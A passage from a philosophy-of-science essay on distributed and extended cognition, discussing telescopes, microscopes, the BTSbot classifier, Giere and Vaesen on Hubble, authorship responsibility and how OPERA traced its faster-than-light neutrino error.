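If we start with the task, we can simply say that the telescope, the spectrograph and the software detected and classified a supernova. Phil Marshall, a deputy director of operations at Rubin, talks this way when he calls the observatory a "discovery machine" in the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026). Calling this observation would not trouble van Fraassen, however, since a survey does not become part of our epistemic community by working well.

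The two starting points also lead to different explanations of mistakes. When Rehemtulla and colleagues compared BTSbot with human scanners, the scanners found 95% of the bright transients and BTSbot found 99%. A scanner who missed a supernova had failed to recognize it, but when BTSbot misses one, nobody has misperceived anything. The developers never looked at that object, though they may have made a poor choice months earlier. To explain the miss, we have to trace the sequence to see whether the subtraction left a faulty image or BTSbot gave a good image too low a score.

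It is harder to say whose result the classification is. Davies and Michaelian's method lists the contributors without identifying one of them as the owner. Wachowski (2018), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, discusses the philosopher Richard Heersmink's view that a person together with her tools can have agency, but only if the tools are closely integrated with her thinking and she uses them without noticing them. On this view, a distributed system with no central control has no agency, so the survey classified a supernova without any agent classifying it. Wachowski does not dispute Heersmink's main claim, but doubts that researchers can always measure how closely people and tools are integrated.

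### What changes when software replaces a person

BTSbot replaced the people who had been scanning for transients. The survey still performs the same task, now with a better component that identified transients 7.4 hours sooner on average and missed fewer of them. For the scanner, though, the change meant no longer looking at the sky through a telescope.

Describing a program by its task can hide what is lost when it replaces a person. BTSbot sorts alerts into bright transients and everything else, but a person doing the same sorting may also notice something nobody asked about. In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, was sorting galaxies by shape for a public project called Galaxy Zoo when she asked about a strange smudge near one of them. It was an enormous cloud of glowing gas, of a kind astronomers had hardly known about. A program that sorted the galaxies perfectly could have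 ignored it. Astronomers can write other programs to look for oddities, but somebody first has to recognize this as a separate task.

People may still be part of the system, because a classifier of this kind learns from examples that people have labelled. Davies and Michaelian require only a one-way flow of information and set no time limit on it, so people who sorted images years ago might still count as parts of the system that classifies a supernova tonight. Starting from the task therefore does not guarantee a system without people, and it may include too many of them.

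### Rivals or different scales

Hutchins calls the two perspectives "hopefully complementary". He places extended minds on a middle scale, as systems somewhat larger than a person that work over seconds or minutes. Brains are smaller distributed systems, and economic markets are larger ones. The two perspectives fit together well in the biologist's case, since what she perceived is a separate question but part of the explanation of how the laboratory established that a chemical stops cells dividing. *The Alleged Coupling-Constitution Fallacy and the Mature Sciences* argues that once researchers specify a task, there is a fact about which parts of the brain, body and world perform it. If so, many apparent disagreements may arise because people have different tasks in mind.

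The sky survey is harder to divide up by scale. Clark says that individual brains are the most active coordinators in the here and now, even when several people work together. But during the night, the survey's software decides which objects deserve a closer look, so no brain is coordinating the work on the short timescale Clark means. He could reply that the survey is not an extended mind at all, because he requires an extended process to belong to a particular agent. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain how the survey picks out a supernova, which is what an astronomer would want explained. The two sides also disagree about whether anyone or anything observed the supernova before a person read the report. Someone who thinks every observation needs an observer has to say that nobody and nothing did.

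No finding could refute the distributed perspective as such, so evidence can only favour one starting point for a particular case. To study microscope use, researchers could have ten biologists each examine the same slides on ten microscopes, including the one they had used for years. If accuracy depended mainly on who was looking, the person would be the better starting point. If biologists did much better on their own microscopes than their general skill and the quality of the instrument would predict, that would suggest that a practised person and her instrument work as a unit, as we would expect from Toon's account. If it hardly mattered who looked, but accuracy changed with how people labelled the slides and passed on their notes, it would be better to start with the task.

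The comparison between BTSbot and the scanners is already a small experiment of this kind. Software could select bright transients at least as well as the people who had done it before, which favours starting with the task when explaining how the survey finds them. Finding new kinds of object may be different. If surveys reported fewer things that nobody had set out to find after dropping human scanning, that would be a reason to start with the scanners, at least when explaining those discoveries.

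## Whether apparatus is part of thinking or only a cause of it

Experiments showing that a biologist and her own microscope work as a unit would give psychologists a good reason to study the two together, but would not by themselves show that the microscope is part of her thinking. Coffee also affects how well she works, and nobody counts it as part of her reasoning. Defenders of embedded cognition think scientific apparatus is more like coffee than it seems, in that it affects thinking greatly and in complicated ways, but from outside.

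### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* by joking that, for Clark, a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They think he and many others commit what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that a thing is part of someone's thinking because it is closely connected to the thinker. When a nerve releases a chemical that makes a muscle contract, the release is tightly connected to the contraction but is not part of it.

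They hold that a process is cognitive because of its own nature, and they propose two conditions. The first is that the process must involve some content that does not derive from anyone's conventions. A fuel gauge represents an empty tank only because people have arranged for it to do so, and the digits in a ship's log also depend on convention. A thought about a tree needs no such arrangement. They argue that people could not have agreed on its meaning, since nobody can pick out the relevant brain state to assign it one. They also apply the condition to the computer game Tetris, where the shapes on the screen are the blocks the player has to turn, not representations of them.

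The second condition is that the process must work in the way that cognitive processes do. One of their examples of a psychological regularity is Weber's law, which concerns the smallest difference a person can notice:

ΔI / I = k

where I is the size of a stimulus, ΔI is the smallest noticeable change in it, and k is roughly constant for a given sense. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 will need a difference of about 20 grams to notice a change in a kilogram. A good laboratory balance does not behave like this. It can detect a milligram whether the pan holds 10 grams or 100. Tools also differ greatly from one another. Adams and Aizawa point out that DVD players, digital cameras and radios all process information, but by different principles, so they doubt that a science of brains combined with tools would find many laws. They accept that thinking could extend outside the head,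 and claim only that the evidence suggests it does not.

In a reply to Adams and Aizawa's chapter, Clark says that their joke about a thinking pencil would work equally well against the brain. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex does not think that there is a spiral in front of the monkey, yet it is part of the system that sees the spiral. Clark appeals to coupling to explain how a pencil could become part of a system that thinks, not to show that the pencil itself thinks, and parts need not have the properties of the whole. He adds that even if thinking requires content that doesn't come from convention, a person reading a notebook has plenty of it in her brain.

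Clark adds that his critics must also appeal to coupling. Even if a component has exactly the right nature to take part in thinking, only its connections can explain why it belongs to one thinker and not to another.

This seems a good answer to the charge of fallacy, but it shows only that conventional symbols could be part of a cognitive process. Clark still needs to say which connections make something part of thinking, since a skull or a blood supply is also closely connected to it. His opponents have a similar gap, since Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

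### What written records do not share with memory

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, makes the conservative case without needing such a theory. He treats embedded and extended cognition as competing explanations of the same facts. If the extended view explains nothing more, we should prefer the embedded one, because it requires less change to what we already believe. He grants that we often cannot understand people's thinking without studying their surroundings, but denies that this makes the surroundings part of the thinking. Similarly, a historian cannot fully understand the German invasion of Poland without studying the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

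Rupert then draws on standard experiments to compare written records with human memory. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower asked people to learn pairs of words, such as "cow" and "ball". One group read sentences that connected the words, and another made up its own. When the experimenters later gave the first word and asked for the second, those who had made up their own sentences did significantly better. Psychologists call this the generation effect. Rupert sees no reason to expect it in people who can look up the answers in a notebook, whoever wrote the sentences.

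In another kind of experiment, people learn the names of married couples, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then says that everyone has divorced and remarried, so that John is now with Mary. People learn the new couples more slowly than the old ones because the old pairs interfere. Someone who writes down the new list doesn't have this problem. Similarly, if a laboratory changes the concentration of a solution, a technician working from memory may keep using the old figure for weeks, while a corrected protocol on the wall gives the new one.

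Rupert concludes that memory and written records are different kinds of thing. Someone might be able to build a notebook that reproduced certain effects seen in human memory, but a notebook could also be built without them, whereas in human memory they are unavoidable.

He also argues that Clark and Chalmers face a dilemma about access. If ready access and automatic trust are enough for belief, anyone with a telephone believes the number of every person whom directory enquiries can find. Clark and Chalmers can avoid this by requiring that the person once consciously endorsed the information, but then something inside the person has a special role after all. The first problem is larger in modern biology, where a geneticist with a reliable sequence database would have beliefs about millions of genes she had never heard of.

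### Headaches, toasters and telescopes

Dror and Harnad (2008), in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, hold that thinking is a conscious state, so a system can think only if it can feel something. They use a migraine to stand for any conscious state. When something gives the US Congress a headache, each member may have one, but Congress does not have one of its own. By the same reasoning, if 3,000 physicists were delighted to find the Higgs boson, each of them felt delight, but the collaboration did not feel any of its own.

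On this view, people can hand over work to a calculator, a library or a colleague, which can greatly increase what they are able to do and even change how they think. But the tools do their work without thinking. A telescope supplies input to an astronomer's thinking, and a car responds to the output of a driver's thinking. Dror and Harnad compare counting tools as part of thinking to describing a slice of bread as part of the state of the toaster. We can talk that way, but it does not help us understand toasters or bread.

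They do not think the skull matters in itself. If surgeons could move parts of a brain two miles away and connect them by radio, the person's thinking would be spread out, because her body would be. They deny only that a telescope becomes part of her body in this sense.

Dror and Harnad partly acknowledge that their criterion has an awkward consequence. When someone works out seven times nine, "sixty-three" comes to mind, but she does not experience her brain finding it. Someone else may fail to remember who wrote a poem, go to sleep, and wake up knowing that it was Longfellow. Dror and Harnad ask how such a retrieval differs from an internet search, since both happen outside awareness, and leave their readers to decide. If only conscious states are cognitive, much of what psychologists study as memory is not, including the processes behind the effects Rupert relies on. But if unconscious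 brain processes count, consciousness cannot be the reason for excluding the search engine.

### Coarser comparisons and useful differences

One way to answer Rupert is to compare memory and notebooks in less detail. Both store information and make it available to guide action. If a Martian's memory showed no generation effect, we would probably still call it memory, so the effect may be a detail of how humans remember rather than part of what remembering is.

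Rupert anticipates this answer. He accepts that we can define a generic kind of memory that includes notebooks, but thinks it would explain very little. We can use the experiments on word pairs to predict how long people will take to learn things and when they will make mistakes, but we can't predict either from the generic definition. The philosopher Mark Sprevak also argues that a description coarse enough to include Martians will include far more than Clark wants, perhaps even books within a person's reach that she has never read. Sprevak takes this as a reason to doubt functionalism, the theory of mind behind the parity principle, rather than to believe that minds extend so far.

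Other defenders of extended cognition, such as the philosopher John Sutton, give up the search for similarities and argue that tools matter because they differ from brains and complement them. Scientists write down measurements because a written record, unlike a memory, does not fade overnight, get mixed up with last week's figures, or shift to fit a favoured hypothesis, and because colleagues can check it. On this view, Rupert's experiments help to explain why science needs written records, and a notebook that worked just like human memory would be of little use.

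Complementarity describes laboratory work better than parity does, but it is a weaker argument for extension. The parity principle at least gave a reason to count a tool as part of thinking, since the tool does what a part of the brain could do. A tool can complement a person without becoming part of her, as a crane complements a builder, and a defender of embedded cognition would also expect scientists to choose tools that make up for their weaknesses. Those who rely on complementarity can reply that the parts of a system usually differ, as pistons differ from spark plugs. But they still need a rule that identifies the parts of a laboratory's thinking as clearly as we can identify the parts of an engine.

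### Coal from Montana and noise from the kitchen

Giere proposes such a rule to keep the boundary of the cognitive system from reaching the coal mines of Montana. The Indiana cyclotron used a great deal of electricity, which came from a power station that burned coal from the western United States. The electricity enabled the cyclotron to produce data but did not affect which data it produced. The person who kept the beam steady did affect the quality of the data, and so was part of the system. Distance is irrelevant under this rule, so if the physicists had sent their data to a computer at the University of Montana for processing, that computer would have been part of the system too.

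The line between the coal and the computer is not entirely firm. If the electricity supply were unsteady, the current in the magnets might vary, and the energy of the beam with it. The power station would then influence the particular results, so by Giere's rule it would be part of the system, but only while the supply was unsteady.

Stray noise raises the same problem more sharply. For years the Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded brief bursts that somewhat resembled signals from deep space. In 2015 astronomers traced them to microwave ovens at the site, which emitted a pulse when someone opened the door before the oven had finished. Giere is certain that anything designed to contribute to the specific quality of the output, and working as designed, is part of the system. He is inclined to include anything else that contributes, even if nobody designed it to or knows about it, though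 he does not think the point is worth arguing over. By this wider rule, the ovens were part of the observatory's cognitive system while they were corrupting its data.

The narrower version leaves out the ovens, but it does not clearly include the Hubble telescope's main mirror, which did not work as designed because it was the wrong shape. The wider version is useful for finding the source of an error, since anything that affects the data could be the source. But it makes "part of the cognitive system" mean the same as "cause of the result", which is the confusion that Adams and Aizawa complain about.

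A rule that mentions the system's task does better here. Magnus points out that specifying a task lets us say when something has gone wrong. If the task is to detect signals from space, the mirror or dish has a function in it, even when it works badly, whereas the oven only interferes. The task must also be cognitive. A dialysis machine takes over the work of a patient's kidneys, but this is not distributed cognition, because cleaning the blood is not a cognitive task even when kidneys do it.

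The disadvantage is that without a task there is no distributed cognition to describe, and people can disagree about what the task is. Such disagreement is most serious for science as a whole. Magnus considers the sociologist Robert Merton's 1942 claim that the goal of science is "the extension of certified knowledge". Merton's norms, such as sharing results and examining all claims sceptically, would then be the procedure for carrying out this task. Magnus objects that science cannot simply aim at truth, because a complete list of the positions of the pebbles on a beach would be true but hardly anyone would want it.

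The philosopher Philip Kitcher first asked how a community should divide its effort among rival approaches, and later suggested that science should pursue the questions citizens would choose after ideal discussion. Magnus thinks the problems in all three accounts come from the function they give to science. A system defined by Merton's function would include any scientist who adds to knowledge, while one defined by Kitcher's later function might also include the people who decide which diseases to study. The boundary of science as a single system therefore depends on what science is for.

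Magnus's definition also does not answer Adams and Aizawa. He mentions three possible replies to the claim that cognition happens only in minds, but does not choose among them. Groups might have minds, cognition might not require a mind, or distributed cognition might only resemble cognition in certain respects.

### Degrees of integration

In *The cognitive integration of scientific instruments*, Heersmink (2016) suggests asking how closely a researcher and an instrument are integrated. This depends on several dimensions, which can vary separately. They are listed here with ratings for a practised biologist using three common pieces of laboratory equipment. The ratings are illustrative and are not Heersmink's own.

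| Dimension | Adjustable pipette | Light microscope | Online gene database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and kind of information flow | Low: she sets a volume and reads it | High: she looks, focuses, moves the slide and looks again | Medium: she sends a query and reads the reply |
| Malleability: how far she can change the information | Low: only the volume setting | Medium: she changes the view but not the specimen's structure | Low: she can filter entries but seldom edit them |
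| Trustworthiness of the information | High after calibration | High for familiar specimens | Varies from entry to entry |
| Procedural transparency: how little attention using it takes | High | High | Medium |
| Informational transparency: how easily she understands what it presents | High: a few digits | High for her, low for a beginner | Medium: she has to interpret codes and annotations |
| Individualisation: how far tool and user have adapted to each other | Medium: a trained hand, but a standard tool | Medium to high if she always uses the same one | Low |

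The microscope rates as the most closely integrated of the three, as we would expect from Toon's account of extended perception. The pipette is harder to interpret because it scores high on three dimensions but gives the biologist almost no information. She trusts it, reads it easily and hardly has to think about using it, but ordinary tools such as spoons are also easy to use. We therefore cannot just add up the ratings, and information flow probably has to reach some minimum before the other dimensions matter to thinking.

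The ratings also drop temporarily whenever the biologist stops to check her microscope, which a yes-or-no answer would not show. But a scale does not settle the original dispute. Someone who accepts only embedded cognition can agree with every rating and still call the microscope a very closely integrated tool. To disagree, a defender of extended cognition has to say how much integration makes something part of thinking, or deny that parts and tools differ sharply.

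### Changing the part and changing the whole

Philosophers of neuroscience have a more experimental way of distinguishing parts from outside causes. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed that something is a working part of a mechanism if it lies within the mechanism and two kinds of intervention succeed:

1. Changing the part changes what the whole does. For example, damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, impairs memory.
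2. Changing what the whole does changes the part. For example, giving someone a memory task alters the activity in the hippocampus.

David Kaplan later recommended this test for deciding how far cognition extends. The sheets of graph paper on the cyclotron's light table do well on it. Redrawing the predicted curve may change how the physicists judge the fit, and asking them to judge a different prediction leads them to slide or replace the sheets. The microwave ovens at Parkes fail because, although they changed the data, giving the astronomers a different object to study would not have changed the ovens. A galaxy that bends light on its way to Hubble fails for the same reason, but it could count as part of the system under Giere's wider rule.

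The test works less well for things a scientist can handle. When a biologist looks for a different stage of cell division, she moves the slide, so the piece of onion root changes position when her task changes. If she covers part of the root, what she sees changes too. The root passes both halves of the test, so we would have to count it as part of her own study of it. Adams and Aizawa would presumably say, as they did of the shapes in Tetris, that the root is the object of the thinking and not part of it.

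The second kind of intervention is also a problem, because nobody can change the physicists' task without changing something in the physicists, usually by speaking to them. They then move the paper with their hands. This could be the whole system affecting one of its parts, or it could equally be a brain affecting a piece of paper outside it. Michael Baumgartner and his co-authors have argued that experiments cannot tell these possibilities apart, because there is no way to intervene on a whole while leaving all its parts alone. Craver's requirement that the part lie within the mechanism also assumes an answer to the question about boundaries. The test can exclude some causes, such as the ovens, but it cannot prove to an opponent that the graph paper is part of the thinking.

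### Distributed cognition as a framework

Nersessian avoids the dispute because she uses distributed cognition only as a framework for analysis, so she does not need to decide whether the people, animals and apparatus in a system are all parts of one mind. The system can be one person with a model, a laboratory, or several laboratories working together, depending on what a researcher wants to explain. To explain one student's experiment on blood vessels, Nersessian includes the flow loop and the baboon, and to explain the flow loop's shape, she includes students who had left years before.

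An ethnographer who adopts distributed cognition as a framework can begin work without a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and can redraw the boundary if it turns out to exclude something important. Rupert's argument from conservatism also loses much of its force, because the ethnographer is not asking anyone to believe that minds extend into notebooks.

The drawback is that nobody can use the framework to prove anything about where thinking takes place. Toon's answer to van Fraassen works only if the microscope is literally part of the biologist's perceptual system, and an ethnographer's finding it convenient to study the two together does not show that it is. A framework is also harder to criticize than a theory, because a researcher who has left out an important influence can widen the system to include it.

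Nersessian does limit where researchers can draw the boundaries of a cognitive system, which she says must include a human being. She says this distinguishes her approach from the actor-network theory associated with Latour, which treats both people and things as actors. Without this requirement, a researcher could draw a boundary around an unattended telescope and its software if that suited her questions. The requirement therefore needs a reason. Dror and Harnad's view that only a conscious being thinks could supply one, but accepting it would mean taking a position on what cognition is.

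## Who acts, who knows and who answers for a result

Nersessian would have a reason to require a human being in every cognitive system if nothing else could be an agent. Giere (2006) argues that people are in fact the only sources of agency in such systems. Whether he is right depends on what "agency" means, and writers on science use the word for at least four things:

- causing an outcome, as a faulty gyrocompass causes a navigator to plot a ship in the wrong place
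- performing a cognitive task, which means producing an output that depends on some information, such as a position from three bearings
- knowing the result, which on most accounts requires a true belief and some justification for it
- answering for the result, which means being the one whom others can rightly ask to defend it, correct it or take the blame for it

The person who acts, the person who knows and the person who answers for a result are often different people. On the *Palau*, the whole team uses its instruments to fix the ship's position, but a bearing taker who misreads the scale causes a wrong fix. If the fix is right, the captain knows the ship's position once the navigator reports it, although the captain took no bearings. The navigator answers to the captain for the position even when somebody else made the mistake.

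Some disputes about collective agents arise because people use the word "agent" differently. In a passage that Giere quotes, Knorr Cetina defines epistemic agency as "the capacity to produce knowledge" and attributes it to experiments at CERN. Producing knowledge is close to performing a cognitive task. Giere agrees that the experiments perform cognitive tasks and denies only that they know anything.

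### A person with a desktop computer

Vaesen discusses Giere's example of a person with a desktop computer. Together they can multiply ten-digit numbers much faster than the person could alone, so Giere counts the pair as a cognitive system. But he thinks it would defy common sense to say that the pair remembers the answer, forgets it, or regrets forgetting it. He concludes that a system can be cognitive even though words such as "knows" and "believes" apply only to the person in it.

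The example is persuasive about regret, because regret involves feeling bad, and the pair has no feelings beyond the person's own. Remembering is a harder case, because the computer stores the answer, and Hutchins calls a ship's log a memory for a similar reason. Consiglio and Martínez Manrique (2021), in *Cognición distribuida*, describe an account by Georg Theiner and two colleagues on which a group can have memory but not consciousness. On this account, a group has a cognitive ability if its members' work is integrated, the group has effects as a single whole, and it either improves on its members' abilities or has new ones. A research team could meet these conditions if its members remembered different things and each knew whom to ask, which psychologists call transactive memory. If the account is right, Giere's example leaves open whether a system can remember.

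Giere also argues that if a falling ball does not know where it is, then the apparatus at CERN, also a physical system, knows nothing by itself. Scientists have to interpret its output before there is a claim for anyone to know. The point about interpretation matters more than the comparison with the ball, since human bodies are physical systems too, and people can know things. But when people say that a collaboration knows the mass of the Higgs boson, they mean the apparatus together with the physicists who interpret its output.

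Giere's position also depends on a distinction between the words "cognition" and "mind". Consiglio and Martínez Manrique explain that he treats "cognition" as a technical term, which researchers can apply wherever it helps them explain something, and "mind" as an everyday term, whose use they should not change. He therefore agrees that Otto and his notebook form a cognitive system but denies that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. On this view, someone who damages the notebook does wrong and disrupts what Otto can do with it, but does not alter his mind.

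Consiglio and Martínez Manrique find this division somewhat arbitrary, because scientists study cognition partly to explain features of minds. In their view, anyone who denies that groups have mental properties needs an argument, and everyday usage does not provide one.

### "It has been scientifically established that"

Giere thinks Knorr Cetina looked for a collective subject because she assumed that all knowledge must have a knower. He calls the assumption reasonable but thinks it causes trouble when applied to CERN. No individual physicist there qualified as the knower, so she chose the experiment, and was then tempted to attribute a kind of consciousness to it as well.

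He proposes instead that we state scientific knowledge impersonally. We can write "it has been scientifically established that p", where p is any claim, without saying who knows p. No physicist could have produced the result alone, but each can come to know it in the ordinary way, for instance by reading the paper.

An impersonal sentence may simply leave out the knower, just as "the window has been broken" leaves out whoever broke it. Giere goes further, taking from John Ziman, a physicist who wrote about the nature of science, the idea that scientific knowledge is reliable and public. The scientists who interpret a result are entitled to claim it because they know how far they can rely on the apparatus and each other. The claim does not become scientific knowledge until they publish it. In the days before the Higgs announcement in 2012, a physicist on CMS could therefore know what her experiment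 had found, although it was not yet scientific knowledge.

If publication is part of producing scientific knowledge, the system that produces this knowledge has to include journals, and Giere concludes that the system is really the whole scientific community. He accepts that such systems have "very fuzzy boundaries", although he had earlier insisted that we can identify particular cognitive systems in space and time. Both can be true if a cyclotron and its staff gather data and the community turns the data into knowledge. But then the cyclotron and its staff do not produce knowledge by themselves, which is close to an objection that Vaesen raised.

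### Vaesen's two systems

Vaesen starts from how parts contribute to a whole. Each part of a watch does something other than keep time, and together the parts keep time. If one part could keep time alone, it would already be a watch, and the other parts would be redundant or belong to a different device.

He then applies this to the Hubble telescope. Φ_HST stands for the job of the whole system, which is to produce knowledge. He divides it very roughly into four smaller jobs:

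- φ₁, capturing data
- φ₂, transmitting the data to Earth
- φ₃, delivering the data in a form that people can use
- φ₄, converting the data into knowledge

He writes the whole system like this:

```
(1)   (Φ_HST, φ₁ → φ₂ → φ₃ → φ₄)
```

Since Giere holds that only people can know things, φ₄ has to happen inside a scientist. Vaesen argues that φ₄ is then the same job as Φ_HST, because both consist in producing knowledge. Like the watch part that keeps time alone, the scientist turns out to be a complete system. The rest of Hubble forms another system, whose job Φ_HST is now only to produce data:

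```
(2)   (Φ_HST, φ₁ → φ₂ → φ₃) → (Φ_Scientist, φ₄)
```

This is the individual picture Giere wanted to replace, in which instruments supply evidence and a person has the knowledge. Vaesen adds that even if the equipment did every calculation and wrote a brilliant report on the age of the universe, Giere would have to say there was no knowledge until a scientist approved the report.

Giere could answer that the whole system produces knowledge although only people possess it, but Vaesen anticipates this reply. Knowledge differs from correct data because somebody has justified and endorsed it, and for Giere this requires a scientist to know that the system is reliable. The scientist therefore turns the data into knowledge, so in Vaesen's view the scientist produces knowledge as well as possessing it.

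The weak point is his claim that φ₄ and the original Φ_HST are the same job. φ₄ turns data into knowledge, whereas the whole system starts with light from distant galaxies. Similarly, a bakery turns flour into bread, while its oven only turns dough into bread. The oven makes the difference between dough and bread, but the mixer is still part of the bakery. What makes the difference also depends on what we compare. If one astronomer has a Hubble image of a galaxy and another has only a hunch, the telescope explains why only the first knows anything about it.

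Vaesen's argument would also divide teams of people, such as the one on the *Palau*. By his reasoning, the plotter alone would produce knowledge of the ship's position, while the bearing takers and the telephones would belong to a separate system that supplies data. Yet the bearing takers clearly helped to produce knowledge that they did not have, and there seems no reason why an instrument could not do the same.

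Vaesen's more modest argument survives this criticism. He needs to show only that (2) explains as much as (1), because a principle of conservatism like Rupert's would then favour (2). One thing's dependence on another is not enough to make them a single system. The sun helps us to see by lighting up objects, but cognitive scientists do not count it as part of the visual system. The bakery example shows that we may treat Hubble and its astronomers as one system, but it does not show that we gain anything by doing so.

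Giere's best answer would be to find an error in (2), and the single arrow between the two systems is a good candidate. When astronomers wrote software to sharpen the pictures from Hubble's faulty mirror, they used their knowledge of optics to improve the data, so that knowledge affected φ₃ as well as φ₄. Vaesen could add an arrow from the scientist back to the telescope, but each extra arrow makes the two systems look less independent.

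### Giere's reply and its critics

Giere (2011), in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, replies that Vaesen has misinterpreted the parity principle, and that he himself rejects it anyway. The complaint has some basis, because Clark and Chalmers's principle concerns only location. Vaesen uses "parity" to mean that people and artifacts both transform and pass on representations, and then extends it to mean that both can have knowledge. Someone can accept that location doesn't matter without accepting that artifacts such as telescopes can have knowledge.

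Because Giere rejects parity, he thinks he can accept distributed cognition without attributing knowledge to Hubble. He describes scientific cognition as centred on human beings but not confined to them. Consiglio and Martínez Manrique defend him against the charge of individualism. They argue that individuals in his account have no privileged role in producing knowledge and are special only because belief, consciousness and agency belong to them.

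Rhee (2017, *Can Scientific Cognition Be Distributed?*) thinks Giere's reply fails, and agrees with Clark that Giere is too conservative in defending the traditional idea of the mind. Vaesen, by contrast, wants philosophers to keep treating cognition as individual until someone demonstrates the benefits of treating it as distributed.

Giere's views are consistent, since a group can perform a task without knowing the result. But he needs a reason, other than ordinary usage, for saying that only people know things. One possible reason is that people who claim to know something have to answer for it. If a colleague asks an astronomer how she knows the distance of a galaxy, she has to defend the figure or withdraw it. Colleagues might also expect this of a collaboration, though they can't expect it of a telescope.

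### What editors require of authors

Medical editors have spelled out what answering for a paper involves. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, a set of recommendations from an international committee of journal editors, an author has to meet four conditions:

1. Contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. Draft the paper or review it critically.
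3. Approve the version for publication.
4. Agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that somebody properly investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

An author should also be able to say which colleagues are responsible for which other parts. People who meet only some of the conditions belong in the acknowledgements. A group can put its name on a paper, but it has to identify the members who take responsibility as authors. The committee excludes chatbots because they cannot be responsible for a paper, however much of the work they did.

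An author can meet the fourth condition without being able to defend every claim. A surgeon who cannot check a paper's statistics, for example, can still make sure that a statistician answers questions about them. This condition would suit a large physics collaboration quite well, but the other conditions would exclude many of its authors. A physicist who calibrated part of the ATLAS detector but never opened the draft would not meet two of them, even though the collaboration gave her the chance to comment.

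Even the medical rules may require too much. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) discusses a 2025 argument by Levy, which uses a distinction from the philosopher David Shoemaker. Roughly, an action is attributable to someone if it expresses what she is like or cares about. She is answerable for it if she can give her reasons, and accountable if others can fairly hold her to some demand, for instance by blaming her. Levy argues that in highly collaborative science, often nobody is answerable for a paper as a whole. One remedy he considers is to make authors responsible only for their own contributions.

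*When disclosure rules are not enough* takes the stricter view that people are responsible for a claim only in name unless they have enough access to the reasons behind it. By this standard, most of the Higgs mass paper's authors are responsible for its main result only in name.

Yet a physicist who sent the two collaborations a question about that paper would probably get a good answer, because they could pass the question to the members who had done the relevant work. Together the members can give reasons that none of them could give alone. This is a better argument that a collaboration can answer for a result than that it believes one.

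### How OPERA traced its mistake

Giving reasons is easier to share than blame, as OPERA's seemingly faster-than-light neutrinos showed. Light takes about 2.4 milliseconds to cover the 730 kilometres from CERN to OPERA's detector, so the neutrinos' apparent lead of 60 nanoseconds was only about one part in 40,000. Reich (2012), in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*, reports two faults:

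- An optical fibre 8 kilometres long carried a GPS time signal to the master clock underground. The analysis relied on a measurement of the delay in the fibre from 2006. When members of the collaboration measured it again in December 2011, the signal took 73 nanoseconds longer because of a faulty connection. The clock was therefore behind, and the neutrinos appeared to arrive 73 nanoseconds too early.
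- The master clock ran fast, gaining 124 nanoseconds every second. This made the neutrinos appear to arrive slightly late, and so hid part of the effect of the fibre.

Together, the faults account for an error of about 60 nanoseconds. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) gives an arrival time compatible with the speed of light.

The physicists and their equipment together carried out the measurement, and the fibre and the clock caused the wrong result. The neutrinos had not outrun light, so nobody could have known that they had. Many of the physicists had endorsed the result, so a scientist's endorsement is not enough to turn data into knowledge, and the timing equipment also has to work.

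The vote of no confidence did not force OPERA's leaders to resign. Commissariat, in *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns*, reports that 55% voted against the spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, short of the 67% needed to remove him. According to Luca Stanco, who led OPERA's group in Padua, many members thought Ereditato had failed to make clear that the result was preliminary. Ereditato was therefore answering for how he had presented the result, not for the fibre. Neither Reich nor Commissariat says who connected the fibre.

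Ereditato maintained that it was right to release an uncomfortable result for scrutiny and then look for an error. The physicist Matthew Strassler asked why the collaboration had not done the checks before announcing anything. CERN's press office told Commissariat that OPERA was not a CERN collaboration and that CERN only sent it a beam of neutrinos.

Finding out what caused the error was therefore a separate inquiry from deciding who should answer for it. Giere had argued more generally, in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* (2008), that an object is not responsible for an outcome just because the outcome could not have happened without it. He was replying to F. Allan Hanson, who wanted to distribute moral responsibility among people and artifacts.

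But people also hold organizations responsible, as they did for Hubble's misshapen mirror. According to NASA's *Hubble Space Telescope*, investigators traced the flaw to the assembly of a device for testing the mirror. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report Blames NASA and Optics Firm for Hubble Telescope Flaws* says the investigators found that workers at the manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had wrongly dismissed at least three major chances to discover the flaw. The investigators also held NASA responsible, because it was in charge of the project and oversaw the work.

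Giere could treat NASA's responsibility as shorthand for that of its managers. But if all those managers had left before the 1993 repair, NASA would still have been obliged to fix its faulty telescope. An organization can have such an obligation whether or not it has beliefs, so it does not have to be a knower to be answerable.

The same separation helps with a puzzle Mark Sprevak raised in a 2022 commentary on Pritchard. Suppose the head of a laboratory has worked with an assistant for so long that the assistant's work has become part of the head's thinking. The assistant then grows bored or ambitious and starts to falsify data. If Pritchard is right about extended knowledge, the head's thinking has gone wrong, and it seems the head should take the blame. In practice, people blame the assistant. Sprevak infers that either we have been blaming the wrong people or Pritchard's account handles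 such cases badly.

Alternatively, the false belief may belong to the head, while the assistant answers for the fraud because the assistant chose to commit it. A process may be part of one person's thinking even though someone else is to blame for tampering with it.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

One way to tell a factual disagreement from a verbal one is to ask whether it would remain if both sides agreed about everything that happened. Why OPERA's neutrinos seemed to arrive early was a factual question, and new measurements answered it. Researchers can also test whether a team remembers more than its members would separately, or catches more of its own mistakes.

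Giere and Vaesen could agree about everything that Hubble transmits and its astronomers conclude, and still disagree about whether the telescope and astronomers form one system or two. Part of their dispute could become factual, however, if fieldwork showed that treating the telescope and astronomers as one system helped researchers predict something, such as which errors would go unnoticed.

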